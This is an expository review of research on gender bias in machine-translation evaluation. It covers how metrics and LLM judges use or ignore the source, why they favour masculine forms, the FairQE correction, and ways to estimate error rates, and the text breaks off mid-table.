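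Two later studies tested LLMs on part of the task. Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems (2025), in *GENDEROUS*, had GPT-4o label the gender of occupational nouns in Greek, German, Spanish and Dutch translations. After comparing its labels with their own, they concluded that human annotation was still necessary. None of their English sentences specified gender, so the comparison didn't test whether GPT-4o could check a translation against a gender cue in the source.

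Manna, Rescigno and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Rethinking Gender Annotation for Bias Evaluation in Machine Translation*, used Qwen3-8B, a newer but small model. They gave it an English sentence from WinoMT, the Italian translation and a noun from the English sentence. The model had to label the matching Italian noun phrase as masculine, feminine or unknown, using "unknown" for forms such as *l'assistente* ("the assistant") that suit either gender. It did not have to judge whether the gender was right.

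On 1,000 translations, Qwen3-8B's labels matched a human linguist's 90% to 92% of the time. But its F1 score for the "unknown" label was only 0.40 to 0.57, compared with 0.63 to 0.67 for WinoMT's older software. It usually assigned a gender to nouns that had none. Its explanations were also inconsistent: for one sentence with *l'assistente*, it correctly described the word as either masculine or feminine, but for another it treated the ending *-e* as making the word feminine.

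## Does giving an evaluator the source ensure that it uses it?

GPT-4o accepted more than a third of the unwarranted gender marking in the Italian and Spanish references, even though its prompt included the English sentence. An evaluator can receive the source and still base its verdict mainly on other evidence, such as a reference or how natural the translation sounds. Gain and colleagues therefore distinguish source access, which means only that the source is among the inputs, from source grounding, where the verdict depends on the source.

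### Swapping the source or the reference

In August 2026, Gain and colleagues tested source grounding in three metrics that take a source, a translation and a reference, and return a score. COMET was trained on human quality ratings. XCOMET-XXL is a larger, related model that was also trained to detect individual errors. MetricX-24 comes from Google.

The researchers used a metric to score 6,902 good translations in 14 translation directions three times each, keeping the translations unchanged. The metric first received the right source and reference. Then the researchers replaced the source with an unrelated sentence in the same language. Finally, they restored the source and replaced the reference instead.

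If a metric judges mainly against the source, replacing the source with an unrelated sentence should lower its score more than replacing the reference, since the translation still matches the source when only the reference changes. The table shows the average scores. The last column divides the drop from replacing the reference by the drop from replacing the source, so a metric that relies mainly on the source should have a value well below 1.

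| Metric | Original inputs | Source replaced | Reference replaced | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET (higher is better) | 0.882 | 0.840 | 0.446 | 10.43 |
| XCOMET-XXL (higher is better) | 0.846 | 0.438 | 0.236 | 1.50 |
| MetricX-24 (lower is better) | 3.23 | 12.47 | 15.59 | 1.34 |

COMET does use the source, since replacing it with an unrelated one lowered the score in 98% of cases. But the average drop was only 0.04. Replacing the reference with an unrelated one lowered the score ten times as much, even though the metric still had the source and a good translation of it.

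MetricX-24's ratio varied by translation direction, which the average doesn't show. It was 1.68 for translation into English and 0.99 out of English, with 0.80 for German, 0.93 for Spanish and 1.70 for Russian. Gain and colleagues suggest that MetricX may rely more on whichever input is in English, but they can't test this because every direction included English. None of the directions was into Italian or Greek.

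None of this measures how the metrics handle gender. An unrelated sentence has different names, topics and numbers, and these could change a metric's score even if "he" or "she" in the English has no effect on it. MetricX-24 could therefore do well on the swap test and still miss every case of misgendering. COMET's result is more worrying, because if an irrelevant source lowers the score by 0.04, a single wrong pronoun seems unlikely to lower it much. This is an inference, because although Gain and colleagues discuss gender as a case where the source is essential, they didn't change only the gender cue and measure the effect.

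The swaps also produce combinations that would rarely occur in practice. When a translation agrees with its reference but not with its source, someone may have attached the wrong source. That could partly justify how little COMET's score changes when the source is replaced with an unrelated one, but not how much it changes when the reference is replaced.

### LLM judges and the case for dropping the source

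LLM judges can also do better with a reference than with the source. In *Lost in the Source Language*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked several models to score translations from 0 to 100 and varied what the prompt contained. The table shows how often a judge ranked two translation systems in the same order as human raters did.

| The judge receives | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
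| Translation only | 75.9% | 73.7% | 72.6% |
| Source and translation | 87.6% | 80.7% | 64.6% |
| Reference and translation | 89.1% | 88.7% | 79.6% |
| Source, reference and translation | 87.6% | 84.3% | 77.0% |

All three models did best when given the reference and the translation without the source. Mistral 7B even did worse with the source and the translation than with the translation alone.

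To estimate what each input contributes, Huang and colleagues calculated Shapley values, which average the effect of adding an input over the possible orders of adding it. For GPT-3.5, adding the source to the translation alone raised accuracy by 11.7 points, and adding it when the reference was already there lowered accuracy by 1.5 points:

(11.7 − 1.5) / 2 = 5.1 points

The same calculation gives 6.6 points for the reference, so the source helped almost as much in ranking whole systems. But it helped very little in scoring single sentences, which is the level at which gender is checked. In English–German, the source added 0.001 to Kendall's tau, compared with 0.073 for the reference.

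Qian, Sindhujan and colleagues, in *What do Large Language Models Need for Machine Translation Evaluation?*, also found that reference translations are important for LLM judges.

On these figures, removing the source would bring the judges' scores closer to human ratings and shorten the prompts, but Huang and colleagues don't recommend it. They interpret the results as a failure of the models to use their knowledge of two languages together, and call for research into using it better. Gain and colleagues object that removing the source because it lowers the correlation with human scores would "optimize the evaluator around its weakness". The judge would still be unable to compare two languages, and nobody would notice.

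A good correlation with human scores doesn't establish that an evaluator uses the source, because a program can agree fairly well with human ratings from the translation alone. GPT-3.5 ordered three quarters of the system pairs correctly without the source, and Huang and colleagues attribute this to fluency. Researchers have also built metrics, called sentinels, that are deliberately given only one of the inputs. In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025), a sentinel given only the translation ranks between 6th and 16th among the metrics, depending on the statistic.

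For judging gender, a reference can replace the source only if the translator chose the gender because of a cue in the source. Suppose the reference for "The doctor lost her phone" has *la doctora*. A judge without the English could correctly reject *el doctor*. But if the reference for "Working as a teacher makes me happy" has *profesor*, the same judge would have equal reason to reject *profesora*, because it can't tell that the English gives the doctor's gender but not the teacher's. Ordinary references are unreliable here because nearly all of those collected for GeNTE used gendered forms, even for ambiguous sources.

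The source can also help a judge. GPT-4o, a later model than those Huang and colleagues tested, was better at recognising gendered wording when the prompt included the English source. Gain and colleagues propose having an LLM judge assess the translation against the source before it receives the reference, but they haven't tested this.

### Masculine versions score higher

Quality estimation metrics score a translation against its source, without a reference. Even so, a metric may make little use of the source, and something else then determines which of two translations scores higher.

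*ACES* (2022), the test set from which Gain and colleagues took their examples, includes items where the right translation can be identified only from the source. On these items, most of the metrics that seemed not to use the source strongly favoured one type of answer rather than choosing at random.

When judging gender, evaluators usually favour the masculine form. *Watching the Watchers* (Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 quality estimation metrics on translations from English. Seven were neural metrics, including several versions of CometKiwi, a relative of COMET that works without references. The other four were LLMs, including GPT-4o, prompted to give a score from 0 to 100.

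The researchers compared human translations that differ only in gendered words. When the source was ambiguous, they divided the feminine version's score by the masculine version's. The English gives no reason to favour either, so the ratio should be 1. For most metrics and languages, it was significantly lower. The exceptions included two versions of MetricX in German. The larger versions of CometKiwi favoured the masculine version more strongly than the smaller ones did.

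The differences are small. Jang and colleagues later measured ratios of 0.983 in Spanish and 0.979 in Italian for CometKiwi 22, and 0.940 and 0.926 for the larger CometKiwi 23 XL. A feminine Italian translation therefore lost about 2% of its score with CometKiwi 22 and 7% with CometKiwi 23 XL.

Zaranis and colleagues also compared the neutral and gendered references from the ambiguous half of mGeNTE in Italian, Spanish and German. All the metrics except MetricX and Mistral 7B scored the gendered references significantly higher, and the gap was largest in Spanish. Someone who follows the norm of gender-neutral translation would want the neutral references to score higher.

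This comparison is less controlled than the one between masculine and feminine, because neutral references often rephrase more than the gendered words. A metric might reasonably lower the score of *Hay pensionistas que están a favor* for weakening a claim about pensioners in general. The researchers acknowledge that these pairs go beyond minimal edits. Some of the penalty may therefore reflect real losses of meaning or naturalness, and nobody has separated the effect of those losses from a bias against neutral forms.

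### When the source states the gender

A masculine preference on ambiguous sources doesn't prove that a metric ignores the English, because the English has no information about gender to use. The better test is a pair of English sentences with opposite gender cues, each with its own translation. A program that ignored the English would favour the same translation for both sources, so its error rate would be at least 50%. (Zaranis and colleagues count ties as errors, which could push it higher.)

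When the gender cue was in the sentence itself, most of the neural metrics were wrong in only 7% to 12% of cases, and GPT-4o in 16%, so they did use gender cues in the source. XCOMET-XXL, which depended more on the reference than on the source in the swap test, was wrong in 8% of cases here, where it had no reference. It can evidently use the source despite its reliance on references. Neither study tested references whose gender contradicts the source.

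Results were much worse when the cue was in the previous sentence, as in a biography that mentions "she" once and then continues without a pronoun. These metrics work on single sentences, so the researchers added the previous English sentence to the source and its machine translation to the target. The LLMs received the previous sentence in English only. The table shows average error rates for eight target languages.

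| Metric | Cue in the sentence, all people | Cue in the previous sentence, men | Cue in the previous sentence, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi 22 | 11% | 10% | 28% |
| CometKiwi 23 XXL | 7% | 8% | 19% |
| XCOMET-XXL | 8% | 9% | 30% |
| MetricX 23 XL | 12% | 24% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 24% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31% | 38% | 81% |

Every metric in the table made more errors about women than about men. Zaranis and colleagues measure this disparity by dividing the error rate for women by the error rate for men, which gives 6.68 for CometKiwi 22. The average error rates in the table give a ratio of only 2.8. The published figure is higher because it averages the ratios of the individual languages, and a language with very few errors about men can have a very large ratio. The ratios range from 0.8 in Arabic to 10.8 in Russian.

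When the researchers left the earlier sentence in English on both sides, CometKiwi 22 misjudged 32% of the men and 25% of the women. Translating that sentence reduced errors about men to 10% but raised errors about women to 28%. Zaranis and colleagues suspect that the translated sentence may push the metric towards masculine forms. If so, a mistake by one translation system can distort the evaluation of another.

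Most of the LLMs' errors are ties. GPT-4o erred in 44% of cases. It gave the right and the wrong gender the same score in 38% and scored the wrong gender higher in only about 6%. The LLMs tended to use just a few values, such as 85, 90, 95 and 100, which makes it hard for a score to reflect one wrong ending. The LLMs were also prompted to judge meaning and grammar in general, not gender. GPT-4o might have done better with a question about gender, so these figures describe a common way of using LLMs more than the limits of what they can detect.

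The disparity also appeared when the neural metrics scored output from Google Translate, with the gender cue in the sentence itself. All seven made more errors about women than about men. CometKiwi 23 XXL had been the exception on human translations, where its average ratio of errors about women to errors about men was 0.87. On machine translations the ratio was 1.62, so a metric that looks fair on human translations may not be fair on the machine translations it normally scores.

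### Effects on training data and output

A difference of a few hundredths in a score hardly matters to someone who only reads it, but it matters more when a program acts on the score. Developers often clean training data by scoring each pair of sentences and discarding those below a threshold. Many translations can lie close to that threshold, so a small penalty can remove a lot of them.

Zaranis and colleagues illustrate this with ambiguous English sentences and their Italian translations. A filter using CometKiwi 23 XXL with a typical threshold of 0.8 keeps 75% of the masculine translations but only 63% of the feminine ones, although the two are equally valid. Filtering 1,000 of each would leave 750 masculine and 630 feminine translations, reducing the feminine share from 50% to about 46%. The researchers didn't train a translation system on the filtered data, so the effect on a system's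 output is unknown.

Metrics can also influence translations directly through reranking, where a system produces many candidate translations and a metric selects the best. Zaranis and colleagues had TowerInstruct generate 50 candidates for each ambiguous sentence, in six languages, and used two versions of CometKiwi to choose among them. They then compared the number of outputs containing words found only in the feminine reference with the number containing words found only in the masculine one. A negative difference means more masculine matches.

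| How the translation was chosen | Feminine minus masculine matches |
|---|---|
| TowerInstruct alone | −45.7 |
| Reranked with CometKiwi 22 | −46.8 |
| Reranked with CometKiwi 23 XXL | −43.5 |

Reranking with CometKiwi 22 made the imbalance slightly worse, while CometKiwi 23 XXL reduced it slightly. Both changes are much smaller than the bias TowerInstruct already had. Their direction is also puzzling, because CometKiwi 23 XXL had the stronger masculine preference when it scored ambiguous sentences. Real candidate translations differ in many ways besides gender, and those differences may explain most of the choices. The filtering result is better evidence of harm than the reranking result.

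### GAMBIT+ and the 2025 shared task

*GAMBIT+* (Filandrianos, Mastromichalakis and colleagues, 2025) extended the test of ambiguous sources to 33 language pairs. The sources are short English texts about people in a wide range of occupations, and Finnish and Turkish translations that also don't specify gender. The 11 target languages include Italian, Spanish and Greek, but not German.

An LLM, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, translated each text with the occupation in one gender, then changed only that gender in a separate conversation. In Greek, for example, *Ο Καθηγητής* ("the professor", masculine) became *Η Καθηγήτρια*. The researchers removed texts whose two versions were identical in any language, which left 8,771 pairs of translations for each language pair.

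A newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, checked a tenth of the data for differences other than gender. It approved 97.6% of the Spanish pairs, 96.5% of the Italian and 95.6% of the Greek, but only 86.8% of the Icelandic. A manual review of about 100 rejected pairs found that most differed only in necessary grammatical agreement, so the data are probably better than these figures suggest.

The organisers of a 2025 shared task, a public competition between evaluation metrics, ran GAMBIT+ on existing metrics and new submissions. All ten metrics in the analysis gave significantly different scores to the masculine and feminine versions. To compare metrics with different scales, Filandrianos and colleagues divided the average difference by the range of each metric's scores:

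normalised difference = |score of masculine − score of feminine| / (highest score − lowest score) × 100%

| Metric | Normalised difference |
|---|---|
| UvA-MT | 104.29% |
| rankedCOMET | 71.09% |
| MetricX-25-QE | 11.93% |
| sentinel-cand (sees only the translation) | 9.70% |
| MetricX-25 | 7.45% |
| baseCOMET | 4.39% |
| CometKiwi 22 | 4.13% |
| Polycand-1 | 3.72% |
| Polycand-2 | 3.36% |
| Polyic-3 | 3.10% |

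The first value can't be right as defined, because the average difference between two scores can't exceed 100% of the range. The published ranges are also suspiciously narrow, which suggests that they cover averages rather than the scores of individual texts. If so, the percentages are too high and the ranking of the metrics is unreliable. The finding that every metric scored the two versions differently doesn't depend on this calculation.

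The sentinel, which serves as a control, never receives the source, so its difference of 9.70% must come entirely from the target text. A metric can therefore acquire a gender preference just by learning which translations people rate highly. The metrics that receive the source may have learned the same preference, and an ambiguous source contains nothing that would correct it.

These figures ignore direction, so Filandrianos and colleagues also calculated which gender each metric favoured for each occupation. The metrics most strongly favoured the masculine for jobs such as ships' engineer, plumber and shotfirer (someone who sets off explosives), and the feminine for jobs such as fashion model, childcare worker and midwife. These preferences follow stereotypes, but the masculine ones were stronger. Averaged over the metrics, the differences were 15% to 18% for the ten most masculine occupations,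 and ranged from 7% to under 1% for the ten most feminine. Nearly every other occupation must therefore have been close to neutral or have favoured the masculine.

The differences also appeared larger when the source was English. For Italian they averaged 22.1% with English sources, compared with 12.6% with Finnish and 12.3% with Turkish. Filandrianos and colleagues suggest that gender associations in English may influence the scores, but they note that this doesn't explain why Greek, Spanish, French and Portuguese show little effect. A simpler explanation may be that UvA-MT, which had by far the largest differences, ran only on English sources and so raises only the English averages.

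### FairQE, a proposed remedy

Jang and colleagues designed FairQE to correct an existing metric without retraining it. It combines the metric with an LLM, GPT-4.1 mini in their experiments, and works in four steps:

1. The LLM looks for gender cues in the source. It classifies words such as "she", "Mrs" and "actress" as explicit, and words such as "doctor", "they" and "colleague" as ambiguous.
2. It produces versions of the translation in other genders by replacing only the gendered words.
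3. The metric scores the original and the new versions. The LLM also scores the original, following a different rule for each type of cue. If the source is ambiguous, gender must not affect the score. If the source states a gender, a mismatch counts as an error.
4. A formula combines the two scores and gives the LLM more weight if the metric seems biased.

For an ambiguous source, the measure of bias b is the difference between the highest and lowest scores that the metric gives to the versions. For a cued source, b is the amount by which a version with the wrong gender outscores one with the right gender. With the authors' settings, the LLM's weight w and the final score are

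w = 5b / (1 + 5b)

final score = w × LLM score + (1 − w) × metric score

Suppose a metric gives a feminine translation 0.75 and its masculine version 0.80, and the LLM would give both 0.95. Then b is 0.05 and w is 0.2. The feminine translation gets 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.79, and the masculine one gets 0.83. The gap shrinks from 0.05 to 0.04 because both scores move a fifth of the way towards 0.95.

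FairQE brought the average feminine and masculine scores closer to parity. With CometKiwi 22, the ratio of feminine to masculine scores for ambiguous sources rose from 0.983 to 0.995 in Spanish, from 0.979 to 0.992 in Italian and from 0.994 to 0.999 in German. Using a stronger LLM, OpenAI's o3, as an ordinary evaluator didn't achieve this. Its ratios were 0.974 in Spanish and 0.966 in Italian, about the same as with GPT-4.1 mini.

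Jang and colleagues report results in Arabic, German and Hindi for sources that state a gender. CometKiwi 22 scored the translation with the right gender higher in 99.2% of the German cases, and FairQE raised this to 99.7%. The improvement in Hindi was much larger, from 55.3% to 74.0%.

Even the best version of FairQE, which uses MetricX-24, scored neutral translations lower than gendered ones. It raised the ratio of neutral to gendered scores from 0.981 to 0.995 in Spanish and from 0.974 to 0.988 in Italian, but Jang and colleagues were aiming for values above 1 in this test.

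FairQE's scores also correlated better with human quality ratings of English–German translations than CometKiwi 22's did, averaging 0.812 compared with 0.743. Greater fairness therefore didn't reduce accuracy, but the higher correlation may have little to do with gender. GPT-4.1 mini alone, with a prompt for finding translation errors, reached 0.830, so including its judgment in FairQE's score could be enough to explain the increase.

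An average near 1 can also hide large differences between sentences. In Spanish, the correction moved the average towards parity, but the standard deviation of the ratios barely changed, from 0.033 to 0.035. In Italian, it fell from 0.054 to 0.024. With CometKiwi 23 XL, FairQE overshot in German, moving the ratio from 0.991 to 1.022, which is further from parity than where it started.

Jang and colleagues describe a Spanish example that went wrong. The English source contains "all those adventurers", and CometKiwi 22 scored the translation with *todos esos aventureros* 0.761 and the one with *todas esas aventureras* 0.747. The LLM found a gender cue when it received the feminine version but not when it received the masculine one. FairQE therefore left the masculine score unchanged and raised the feminine score to 0.842, which turned a gap of 0.014 in favour of the masculine version into a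 gap of 0.081 in favour of the feminine one. Jang and colleagues attribute the missed cue to the frequent use of *aventureros* as a masculine generic, which makes it harder to recognise as a gendered form.

FairQE gave the LLM the source and told it to classify the cue from the source alone. The English was identical both times but the results differed, so the Spanish translation must have influenced the LLM despite the instruction.

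The cue detector made other mistakes too. It correctly classified 67% of the ambiguous English sentences with German translations as ambiguous, but reported an explicit cue in 22%, both types of cue in under 1% and no cue in 11%. It did better on sentences that state a gender, classifying 91% correctly. Jang and colleagues consider the damage limited because the ratio was still 0.993 for the ambiguous sentences in which the detector reported an explicit cue. But CometKiwi 22 averaged 0.994 on the whole German set without any correction, so there is no sign that FairQE helped with those sentences.

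## What happens when nobody has labelled the source?

Most text that people translate is new, so no annotator has recorded which gender the source calls for. The share of ambiguous sources is also unknown and may be far from the even split in mGeNTE. In *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate*, Johnson (2018) estimated that about 10% of the Turkish queries sent to the service were ambiguous, meaning they had both a feminine and a masculine English translation.

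A hospital that wants to check the Spanish versions of its English letters has three options. It can combine a target-only classifier with a second program that labels each English sentence as cued or ambiguous. It can give the English and Spanish texts to one LLM judge. Or it can pay bilingual reviewers to read a sample.

### Can a program label the source?

Savoldi and colleagues tested this as part of a larger experiment on neutral translation. They gave five open language models the English sentences in mGeNTE and asked each model to label whether the source called for gendered or neutral wording and to provide a translation that matched the label. Every prompt contained four worked examples. Some also told the model it was a specialist in neutral language, gave it guidelines for neutral wording, or did both.

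The models labelled the sources well. Their macro-F1 scores, which average the F1 scores for the two labels, ranged from 0.83 for Phi 4 in Greek to 0.94 for Llama 3.3 70B in Italian, Spanish and German. On an evenly split test, a score of 0.94 means about 94% of the labels were right.

The models were much worse at acting on the labels. Sources with gender cues consistently got gendered translations, but ambiguous sources often did too, especially in Greek and Italian. After writing the label "neutral", many of the models produced a gendered translation more often than a neutral one. Qwen 2.5 72B produced the most neutral wording overall, though it wasn't the best labeller. Larger models gained more from the extra instructions, and without those instructions Llama 3.3 70B did no better than the small models.

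To find out why, Savoldi and colleagues estimated how much each part of the prompt contributed to Qwen's output. The label "neutral" contributed about as much to gendered translations as to neutral ones, so writing the label apparently didn't steer the model towards neutral wording.

An evaluator needs only the label, so these results look encouraging for the first option. However, the same analysis suggests that Qwen labelled ambiguous sentences mainly from the task description and hardly used the English sentence. Words such as "he" and "her" seem to have had more influence when it labelled cued sentences. Savoldi and colleagues conclude that the model looks for such words and defaults to neutrality if it finds none.

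That strategy suits mGeNTE, whose makers used similar words to find the cued sentences, but it could fail on other text. In "She thanked the doctor", the pronoun doesn't indicate the doctor's gender, so labelling the sentence "cued" would mean wrongly accepting the masculine *el doctor*. A generic "his" would cause the same mistake. FairQE's cue detector, which worked on different sentences, recognised only 67% of the ambiguous ones.

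### Two programs or one judge?

The published figures allow a rough comparison of the first two options for Italian. Suppose the source labeller is right about 94% of cued sources and 94% of ambiguous ones. A second program checks whether the translation is gendered, and the system flags gendered translations of sources labelled ambiguous. If the two programs err independently, multiplying their rates gives the last two rows of the table. The first row shows how GPT-4o did when Piergentili and colleagues gave it both the source and the translation.

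| Set-up | Unwarranted marking flagged | Correct gender wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reads both texts | 51.9% | 15.0% |
| Source labeller and the GeNTE classifier | about 72% | about 6% |
| Source labeller and GPT-4o reading only the Italian | about 84% | about 6% |

On these assumptions, splitting the task works much better, probably because a labeller that sees only the English can't be misled by a masculine generic in the translation, as GPT-4o may have been. But nobody has tested these combinations, and the figures for reading the Italian come from human reference translations. GPT-4o recognised only about half of the gendered translations produced by GPT-4, so every set-up in the table would probably miss more errors on machine output.

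A single label per source also can't cover a sentence that mentions people who need different wording, such as "My sister thanked the citizens". mGeNTE avoids such sentences, but the hospital's letters may contain them. An LLM judge that annotates each phrase could in principle treat the sister and the citizens separately. To detect misgendering, both programs would also have to distinguish masculine from feminine.

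### What the 92% accuracy measures

To score the translations in their experiment, Savoldi and colleagues adapted the prompt that had given Piergentili and colleagues their best results, and wrote a Greek version. They checked their judge, GPT-4o, against native speakers' labels for 1,000 machine translations, 250 per language. It agreed with the labels on 92% of the translations, with a macro-F1 of 0.87.

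| Language | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o macro-F1 | Qwen 2.5 72B accuracy | Qwen 2.5 72B macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 96% | 0.94 | 90% | 0.86 |
| Italian | 92% | 0.87 | 87% | 0.78 |
| German | 89% | 0.85 | 84% | 0.79 |
| Greek | 89% | 0.80 | 88% | 0.78 |

As the judge, GPT-4o is given the English and asked whether gendered wording is correct, but the native speakers labelled each translation only "gendered" or "neutral". The 92% therefore shows how well GPT-4o recognised gendered wording in machine translations, not how well it judged whether the English justified that wording.

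That was enough for the experiment because mGeNTE's gold labels identified which sources were ambiguous. A gendered translation of an ambiguous source counted as a failure regardless of the judge's assessment. But with only two labels, the good results on cued sources don't rule out misgendering.

The hospital has no gold labels and would need the full verdict. The best evidence on that is the three-label test by Piergentili and colleagues, where GPT-4o's accuracy was between 77% and 84%. No one has shown that a judge working without gold labels reaches 92%. For Greek, Savoldi and colleagues report only the two-label result.

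The macro-F1 scores are lower than the accuracies because they give both labels equal weight. Neutral translations were probably rarer, and mistakes about a rare label barely affect accuracy. Half of the sample was meant to come from cued sources, whose translations often contain obvious signs of gender such as titles. That may be why GPT-4o did better here than on GPT-4's translations, which all came from ambiguous sources.

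### The same judge on other systems' output

A judge may be more accurate on one system's translations than on another's. Hackenbuchner and colleagues used four systems to translate their 510 ambiguous English sentences, such as "The clever assistant finished the work", into Greek, German, Spanish and Dutch. They labelled every translation female, male, neutral or erroneous. They then gave GPT-4o the translations without the English and asked it to name the person in each sentence and choose one of the same labels. The table shows its agreement with the human labels, measured by kappa.

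| System that translated | Greek | German | Spanish | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepL | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| Google Translate | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.09 |

The Dutch result reflects a disagreement about what counts as neutral. Most Dutch occupational nouns have no feminine equivalent, and people use them for anyone. Hackenbuchner and colleagues followed the main Dutch dictionary and labelled these nouns neutral, but GPT-4o labelled most of them male. Their prompt didn't explain the rule, and one that did might have avoided much of the disagreement.

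The differences within a language are harder to fix. In German, the same judge with the same prompt had a kappa of 0.74 on DeepL's translations and 0.18 on EuroLLM's. EuroLLM made the most mistakes of the four systems. GPT-4o seldom used the "error" label, so it probably assigned a gender to many translations that the annotators had rejected as faulty. If the hospital validated a judge on one translation system and later switched to another, it would have to validate the judge again.

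### From flags to a true rate

Even a judge with known error rates can give a misleading count. In Italian, GPT-4o flagged 51.88% of the unwarranted gendered forms as wrong, but it also flagged 15.01% of the correct ones. At these rates, it would flag about 150 of 1,000 gendered translations even if all of them were correct.

| | 700 unwarranted, 300 correct | 100 unwarranted, 900 correct |
|---|---|---|
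| Real cases flagged | 363 | 52 |
| Correct translations flagged | 45 | 135 |
| Total flagged | 408 | 187 |
| Share of flags that are real | 89% | 28% |

The judge flags too few translations when unwarranted gender marking is common and too many when it is rare. One system has seven times as many real cases as the other but only about twice as many flags. In the second column, an editor who trusted the flags would remove gender from 135 translations where the source states it.

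Anyone who knows both error rates can correct the total. The flagged share consists of the real cases that the judge detects and the correct translations that it flags by mistake:

flagged share = detection rate × true share + false-flag rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share − false-flag rate) / (detection rate − false-flag rate)

This is (0.408 − 0.150) / (0.519 − 0.150) = 0.70 for the first system and (0.187 − 0.150) / (0.519 − 0.150) = 0.10 for the second. The correction recovers both shares, but it can't show which 52 of the 187 flags are real.

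It also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the new text as on the test text. The rates in the three languages that Piergentili and colleagues tested give little reason to expect that.

| Language | Detection rate | False-flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 51.88% | 15.01% |
| German | 81.37% | 23.06% |
| Spanish | 58.98% | 20.78% |

If 10% of a set of gendered German translations were unwarranted, GPT-4o would flag 28.9% of the set. Correcting that figure with the Italian rates would put the true share at 38%. If 70% were unwarranted, the same mistake would give an estimate of 133%, which is impossible, so the error would be obvious. The 38% estimate looks plausible, so the error would be easier to miss.

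The rates could also change within a language. They were measured on references from parliamentary debates, where many unwarranted forms are masculine generics for groups such as citizens. If GPT-4o misses these generics more often than it misses a masculine form for one patient, its detection rate would be higher on hospital letters. Savoldi and colleagues warn that a commercial model's owner may change or withdraw it, and a new version would need new rates. An open judge such as Qwen avoids that problem but is somewhat less accurate.

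The example also leaves out neutral translations. In practice, the judge would misclassify some of them as gendered, which could add more false flags. In the Italian test, GPT-4o misclassified about 10% of the neutral references for ambiguous sources and 17% for cued sources.

### Having people read a sample

Human review avoids these assumptions and can be more precise with fewer translations. Suppose again that 10% of the gendered translations are unwarranted. If bilingual reviewers checked a random sample of 200 and made no mistakes, their estimate would have a 95% margin of error of about 4 percentage points. A corrected estimate from GPT-4o's verdicts on 1,000 translations would have a margin of about 9 points, even if its Italian error rates applied exactly. The margin is wider because the correction magnifies random variation in the number of flags, and because the error rates are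 themselves estimates from 746 sentences of each kind.

Reviewers find individual errors less efficiently when they read translations at random than when they read the ones GPT-4o flagged. In 187 random translations, they would find about 19 unwarranted forms, compared with 52 in the 187 that GPT-4o flagged. But if they read only the flagged translations, they would never see the other 48 unwarranted forms, which GPT-4o missed.

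The hospital could get both benefits by having reviewers read 100 random flagged translations and 100 random unflagged ones. In this example, about 28% of the first group and 6% of the second would be unwarranted. Each percentage then counts in proportion to the size of its group:

0.187 × 0.28 + 0.813 × 0.06 ≈ 0.10

This is about as precise as a random sample of 200 and would find about 34 errors instead of 20. The judge's accuracy on mGeNTE also doesn't matter, because the reviewers measure the judge's mistakes on the hospital's own letters. With a very poor judge, the estimate would still be valid, but the flags would no longer help find errors.

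The reviewers need written rules, particularly on whether a masculine generic counts as masculine. Without them, two careful reviewers could disagree about every instance of *los pacientes*.

### Offering alternatives to the user

When a user is waiting for a translation, the system can also show several versions and let them choose. It still has to detect when the source leaves gender open, or it would offer a masculine version of "my sister".

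Google's first method for whole sentences, which Johnson described in 2018, started by checking whether the Turkish source was ambiguous in gender. The Turkish pronoun *o* means "he", "she" or singular "they". Turkish can also omit the pronoun, so *Biliyor mu?* may mean "Does she know?" or "Does he know?", and a list of pronouns wouldn't find every ambiguous sentence. Google therefore trained a classifier on thousands of Turkish examples that people had rated. If it classified a query as ambiguous, the translation model produced feminine, masculine and default versions.

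The last step compared the gendered versions and showed them only if gender was the sole difference. If one had "really" and the other "actually", the user saw just the default translation. Such checks kept users from seeing mistakes, but the system offered alternatives for only about 60% of the queries that qualified.

*A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2020) reports that Google had switched to a different method. The system first produced one English translation and checked whether it had a gender that the source lacked. If so, a second model rewrote the translation in the other gender, for example by changing "he" to "she". Because the second version came from the first, the two rarely differed in other ways.

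The new method didn't need a classifier for each source language, and Google used it for Turkish, Finnish, Hungarian and Persian. When the system showed alternatives, it was right to do so 97% of the time. The old method chose a gender not specified in the Turkish source 60% less often than a system that offered no alternatives, and the new method did so 95% less often.

This success doesn't carry over easily to translation from English. None of the four source languages has gendered pronouns, so when the English translation contains "he" or "she", the system has usually added it. A feminine form in an Italian or Spanish translation may instead come from a "she" in the English source. When Google introduced alternatives for English–Spanish sentences in 2020, it used the older method, which examines the source first.

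### When a rewriter can ignore the source

Rarrick, Naik and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English*, set out when a program can safely rewrite a translation without reading the source. The source language must have no gendered pronouns, and neither the source nor the translation may contain other gendered words, such as "mother" or "male". No earlier sentence may have established anyone's gender. The program must also give everyone the same gender, so it doesn't need to work out which pronouns refer to whom. "She gave him her umbrella" can then become "He gave him his umbrella" or "They gave them their umbrella", whatever the wording of the source sentence.

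The assumptions can fail even when the English marks gender only with pronouns. A translator might translate a Turkish sentence about a man playing the piano while a woman watches television as "He plays piano while she watches tv". Swapping the pronouns would contradict the source, because the Turkish uses the nouns *adam* ("man") and *kadın* ("woman").

Gendered nouns cause more trouble. In Turkish, *kardeş* means a sibling of either gender and *kız kardeş* means a sister. Two Turkish sentences that differ only in the word *kız* can both become "He asked his sister if she would visit". If the source says *kardeş*, the translator added the sister's gender, and the wording for each person can be masculine, feminine or neutral, which gives nine valid combinations. If the source says *kız kardeş*, only the wording for the person asking can change, which leaves three. No program given only the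 English could tell which word the source used.

In *GATE X-E*, Rarrick, Naik and colleagues (2024) therefore gave GPT-4 both texts. Their test set has between 1,250 and 1,850 examples for each of Google's four source languages, with human translations in feminine, masculine and, where possible, neutral versions. GPT-4 had to produce all three or state that no alternatives were possible, and an answer counted only if it matched the reference exactly.

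| Source language | Only pronouns carry gender | Gendered nouns occur | Nothing should change |
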